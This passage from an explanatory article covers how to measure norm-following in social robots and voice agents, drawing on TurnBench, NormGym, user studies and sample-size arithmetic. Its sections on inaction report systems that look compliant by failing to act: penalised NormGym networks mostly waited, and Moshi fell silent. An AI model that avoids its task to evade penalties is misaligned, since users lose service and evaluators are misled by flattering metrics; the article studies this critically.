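| Easy Turn | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| SoulX-Duplug | 91.3% | 6.6% | 4% |
| Lychee-FD | 55.2% | 12.0% | 4% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 63.4% | 65.6% | 54% |

Tossing a coin would get both right in 25% of pairs, so three of the four systems did worse than chance. Easy Turn was unlikely to do better, because it received only the remark and not the conversation before it. The speech is synthetic, and the researchers emphasised the start of each interruption, which may have made interruptions easier to recognise.

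### How an average hides inaction

Suppose a clinic tests three robots on 100 trips each to a pharmacy counter with a queue. These figures are made up:

| Robot | Trips completed | Trips without a violation | Average of the two | Joint success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never leaves its corner | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always pushes in | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Waits on 40 trips, pushes in on 60 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

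The third robot completes all 40 trips on which it waits. The pharmacist turns it away on 40 of the other 60. All three robots have the same average, although only the third ever completes a trip politely. The third robot scores higher than the others on joint success, but the idle robot and the pushy one score the same, so the clinic also needs the separate figures.

Violations per hour can mislead in the same way, since a robot that rarely speaks has few chances to interrupt. A better measure is violations per opportunity, such as per queue the robot meets or per pause in a visitor's speaking turn.

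The penalised networks in NormGym are a real example of inaction, since they spent over half their steps waiting. The simpler network's gain in joint success was only two runs out of 150, which could easily be chance. Despite the waiting, it collided at least once in 64.7% of its runs. Li and colleagues also measured how long the other agents took to reach their goals. This could reveal a robot that obstructs others without breaking any rule on the engineer's list, for example by stopping in a doorway. The weaker language models slowed the other agents down.

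### Tracing the trade-off

A single test shows how a robot behaves with one penalty. Repeating the test with a different penalty each time gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much task performance the robot loses for each reduction in violations.

The waiting rule for replies is an example, using the same figures for pauses and turn ends as before. Robot A treats all silences alike, while Robot B uses the better predictor to separate likely turn ends from likely pauses.

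| Cost of a cut-in | A: average delay | A: pauses cut into | B: average delay | B: pauses cut into |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 s | 37% | 0.23 s | 17% |
| 5 | 0.75 s | 22% | 0.39 s | 12% |
| 20 | 1.20 s | 9% | 0.73 s | 5% |

The full curves show that B is better. At a penalty of 20, B replies about as fast as A does at a penalty of 5, and it cuts into 5% of pauses instead of 22%. If the clinic tested A only at a penalty of 20 and B only at a penalty of 5, A would seem more polite, because it would cut into 9% of pauses and B into 12%.

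For a robot trained by reinforcement learning, each point on the curve requires at least one new training run. Runs with the same penalty can differ by chance, so engineers should train the robot several times with each penalty. They should then choose the penalty using one set of trials and report results from another, because the penalty that performs best in the first set may have done so partly by luck.

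### Changing the setting

A robot may have learned the layout of one room instead of a norm or even the task. Without penalties, NormGym's simpler network completed every task in the café where it trained, but its task success fell to 23.7% in other settings.

A test can also change how the people around the robot behave. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded in every run for six of the eight. At a clinic, engineers could test the robot with a different queue layout, a noisier room or visitors who pause for longer. Changing one of these at a time would show which causes trouble.

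### What TurnBench measures and misses

TurnBench tests the timing decisions behind polite conversation. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TurnBench*, recorded 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors, covering six types of talk, such as casual chat, argument and instruction. Three annotators labelled every stretch of speech. The benchmark asks these questions about a system:

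- Does it detect the end of a turn, or does it also trigger during pauses?
- Does it detect an interruption, or does it also trigger on backchannels and noise?
- How long does it take to commit to each decision?

Some of the results for 14 systems were:

| System | Turn ends detected | Pauses taken for turn ends | Median delay | Interruptions detected | Backchannels and noises taken for interruptions | Median delay |
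| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s | 99.0% | 45.8% | 0.18 s |
| SmartTurn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1.02 s | 10.7% | 9.3% | 0.16 s |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s | 94.5% | 10.7% | 0.99 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s | not tested | not tested | not tested |

No system reacted quickly while also reliably ignoring backchannels and catching interruptions. An interruption and a backchannel are indistinguishable at the first sound, so a system that reacts within 0.2 seconds either stops for many backchannels or misses many interruptions. VAP waits about a second and makes far fewer mistakes. That may be quick enough for interruptions, because the people in the recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after someone began to interrupt them. When the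 speaker changed without an interruption, the next speaker typically started 0.15 seconds before the previous one had finished, and no system came close to that timing without many false alarms.

Moshi is another example of a system that seems polite because it often fails to respond. It triggered during fewer pauses than VAP, but it gradually fell silent in long sessions and missed more than three-quarters of turn ends.

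In every case Jiang and colleagues could test, all 14 systems mistook backchannels and noise for interruptions more often in casual chat than in argument. A single overall score would hide that difference, which matters for a robot that chats with visitors.

The benchmark omits some serious errors. It penalises a false end of turn only if it falls within a labelled pause, so a system that declares the turn over while the speaker is mid-sentence usually isn't penalised. A response up to three seconds late still counts as a detection, although a visitor might find that delay awkward. The recordings come from a studio and involve only two people, and recorded speakers cannot react to what a system does. Nobody asked the speakers which interruptions they minded. Skantze and Irfan's study comes closer to measuring the norm, because people marked where the robot had interrupted them.

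Sesame, the company behind TurnBench, develops voice agents, so it has a commercial interest in how the field measures them. In Sesame's announcement of the benchmark, Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues write that the company used the same method to develop its own models. None of those models is among the 14 in the published results. Sesame has released the recordings and the scoring code, so others can check much of the work. It withholds the labels for the final test so that developers can't tune their systems to them.

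### How people react to a rude robot

Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, tested people's reactions at the University of Waterloo. Participants competed with a mobile robot in a scavenger hunt, taking five turns each, and believed they would earn $2 for every object they found. For half of them, the robot rammed boxes marked "Fragile", used up half of the participant's turn, made a loud noise in a lab that was supposed to be quiet, and stole a cup from the participant's bin. For the other half, it broke no norms. Hidden operators partly controlled it in both groups. The analysis covers 60 people, 30 in each group:

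| Questionnaire score (range) | Robot kept the norms | Robot broke the norms | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (5–25) | 14.7 | 12.6 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.6 | 14.8 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.6 | 35.0 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.9 | 17.9 | 0.18 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 0.93 |
| User experience (8–40) | 30.5 | 29.0 | 0.20 |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the violations had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the rude robot lowered trust and enjoyment and raised discomfort, with no significant effect on the other three scores. But the more scores a researcher compares, the more likely at least one *p* is to fall below the threshold by chance. A standard correction for six comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and only the *p* for discomfort is below that.

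Another weakness of the experiment is that some participants may simply have disliked losing, since the rude robot often won by one object while participants usually beat the polite one. The experiment also cannot show what each violation contributed, because everyone in the first group experienced all four. Of the four violations, taking the participant's time is the closest to cutting in. Of the 30 people, 28 noticed it, but their ratings of its severity were not significantly above the middle of the scale. Lawrence suggests that most of them already knew where their next object was and so lost little.

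Skin sensors showed more arousal during all four violations than at rest, but heart-rate measurements showed no significant difference from rest. Only 25 people provided usable sensor data. A conference paper by Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023) reports on the same scavenger hunt, so it is not independent confirmation.

Another competitive game gave partly similar results. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, co-authored by Brian Scassellati, 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or merely stretched its hand. All three violations provoked strong emotional reactions, but only cheating led people to speak more to the robot.

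In *Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026), a robot asked 59 children aged 8 to 10 about some videos. It interrupted 30 of them while they answered and let the other 29 finish. The change in the children's ratings of the robot did not differ significantly between the two groups on any of five questions, including ones about trust and likeability.

This is weak evidence that children don't mind interruptions. They gave the second ratings only after the robot had also failed to understand them, usually three times in a row, which may have masked the effect of the interruption. With groups this small and a correction for testing five questions, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, of nearly one standard deviation. The children's behaviour did change, as 21 of the 25 interrupted children in the analysis dropped their answer and moved on to the robot's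 next question. A questionnaire alone would not have shown that they didn't get to finish.

*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* surveys researchers on how they think norm-following affects people's perception of robots in general, and on what would make a good benchmark. Their answers can help in designing tests, but they are weaker evidence than measurements of how visitors react.

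### Who decides what counts as a violation

TurnBench scores systems only on events where at least two of its three annotators agree on the label and its timing. This rule keeps 85.8% of the labelled events. For the excluded events, the annotators mostly agreed on the timing but not on whether someone was taking the floor. Because the benchmark leaves out these doubtful cases, a system may perform better on it than in a conversation that has many of them. Jiang and colleagues also released each annotator's labels, so others can study the disagreements.

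A clinic could report the disagreement by publishing the violation rate at each level of agreement, which is more honest than choosing one rate. Suppose three judges review 100 of the robot's replies. All three call 3 of the replies interruptions, exactly two call another 5 interruptions, and only one calls another 12 interruptions. The violation rate is then 3% if the judges must be unanimous, 8% if a majority is enough, and 20% if one judge is enough.

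Judgments also depend on what happened beforehand. Kaptelinin (2024), in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, had 24 people sit in as fellow customers while a robot waiter and an actor playing a customer were polite or rude to each other. They generally disliked the robot's rudeness but found it fairer and more justifiable when the customer had been rude first. A judge who hears only the robot's reply might therefore judge it differently from one who hears the whole exchange.

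When a robot may have interrupted a visitor, she is the best judge of whether she had finished speaking. When it may have pushed into a queue, it makes sense to ask the people in the queue, since they wait longer as a result. Outside judges are still useful when visitors are too polite to complain.

### How many trials show that violations are rare

Suppose the clinic allows at most one cut-in per hundred conversations. If the robot's true rate is 1%, it has a 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting through *n* conversations without a cut-in. This chance falls below 5% at 299 conversations, so the clinic needs 299 without a cut-in to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a violation rule out rates above about 3/*n*. With one cut-in, the clinic needs about 470 conversations to reach the same conclusion, and with two, about 630.

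A robot that cuts in once in 200 conversations is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of passing such a test, which requires 299 conversations without a cut-in. So the clinic should plan a longer test that allows for a few violations.

These numbers include only conversations in which the robot could have cut in during a pause. If one visitor in four pauses mid-turn, the clinic needs about 1,200 conversations to observe 299 such visitors. The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. Thirty conversations with each of ten staff members would provide little evidence of how the robot behaves with visitors who pause more than any of the ten.

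Pooling different norms can also make a test look larger than it is. In each setting, NormGym has 150 test runs but only three for each norm. A robot with no violations in all 150 runs would probably have an overall violation rate below 2%. For any one norm, three runs without a violation rule out only rates above 63%.
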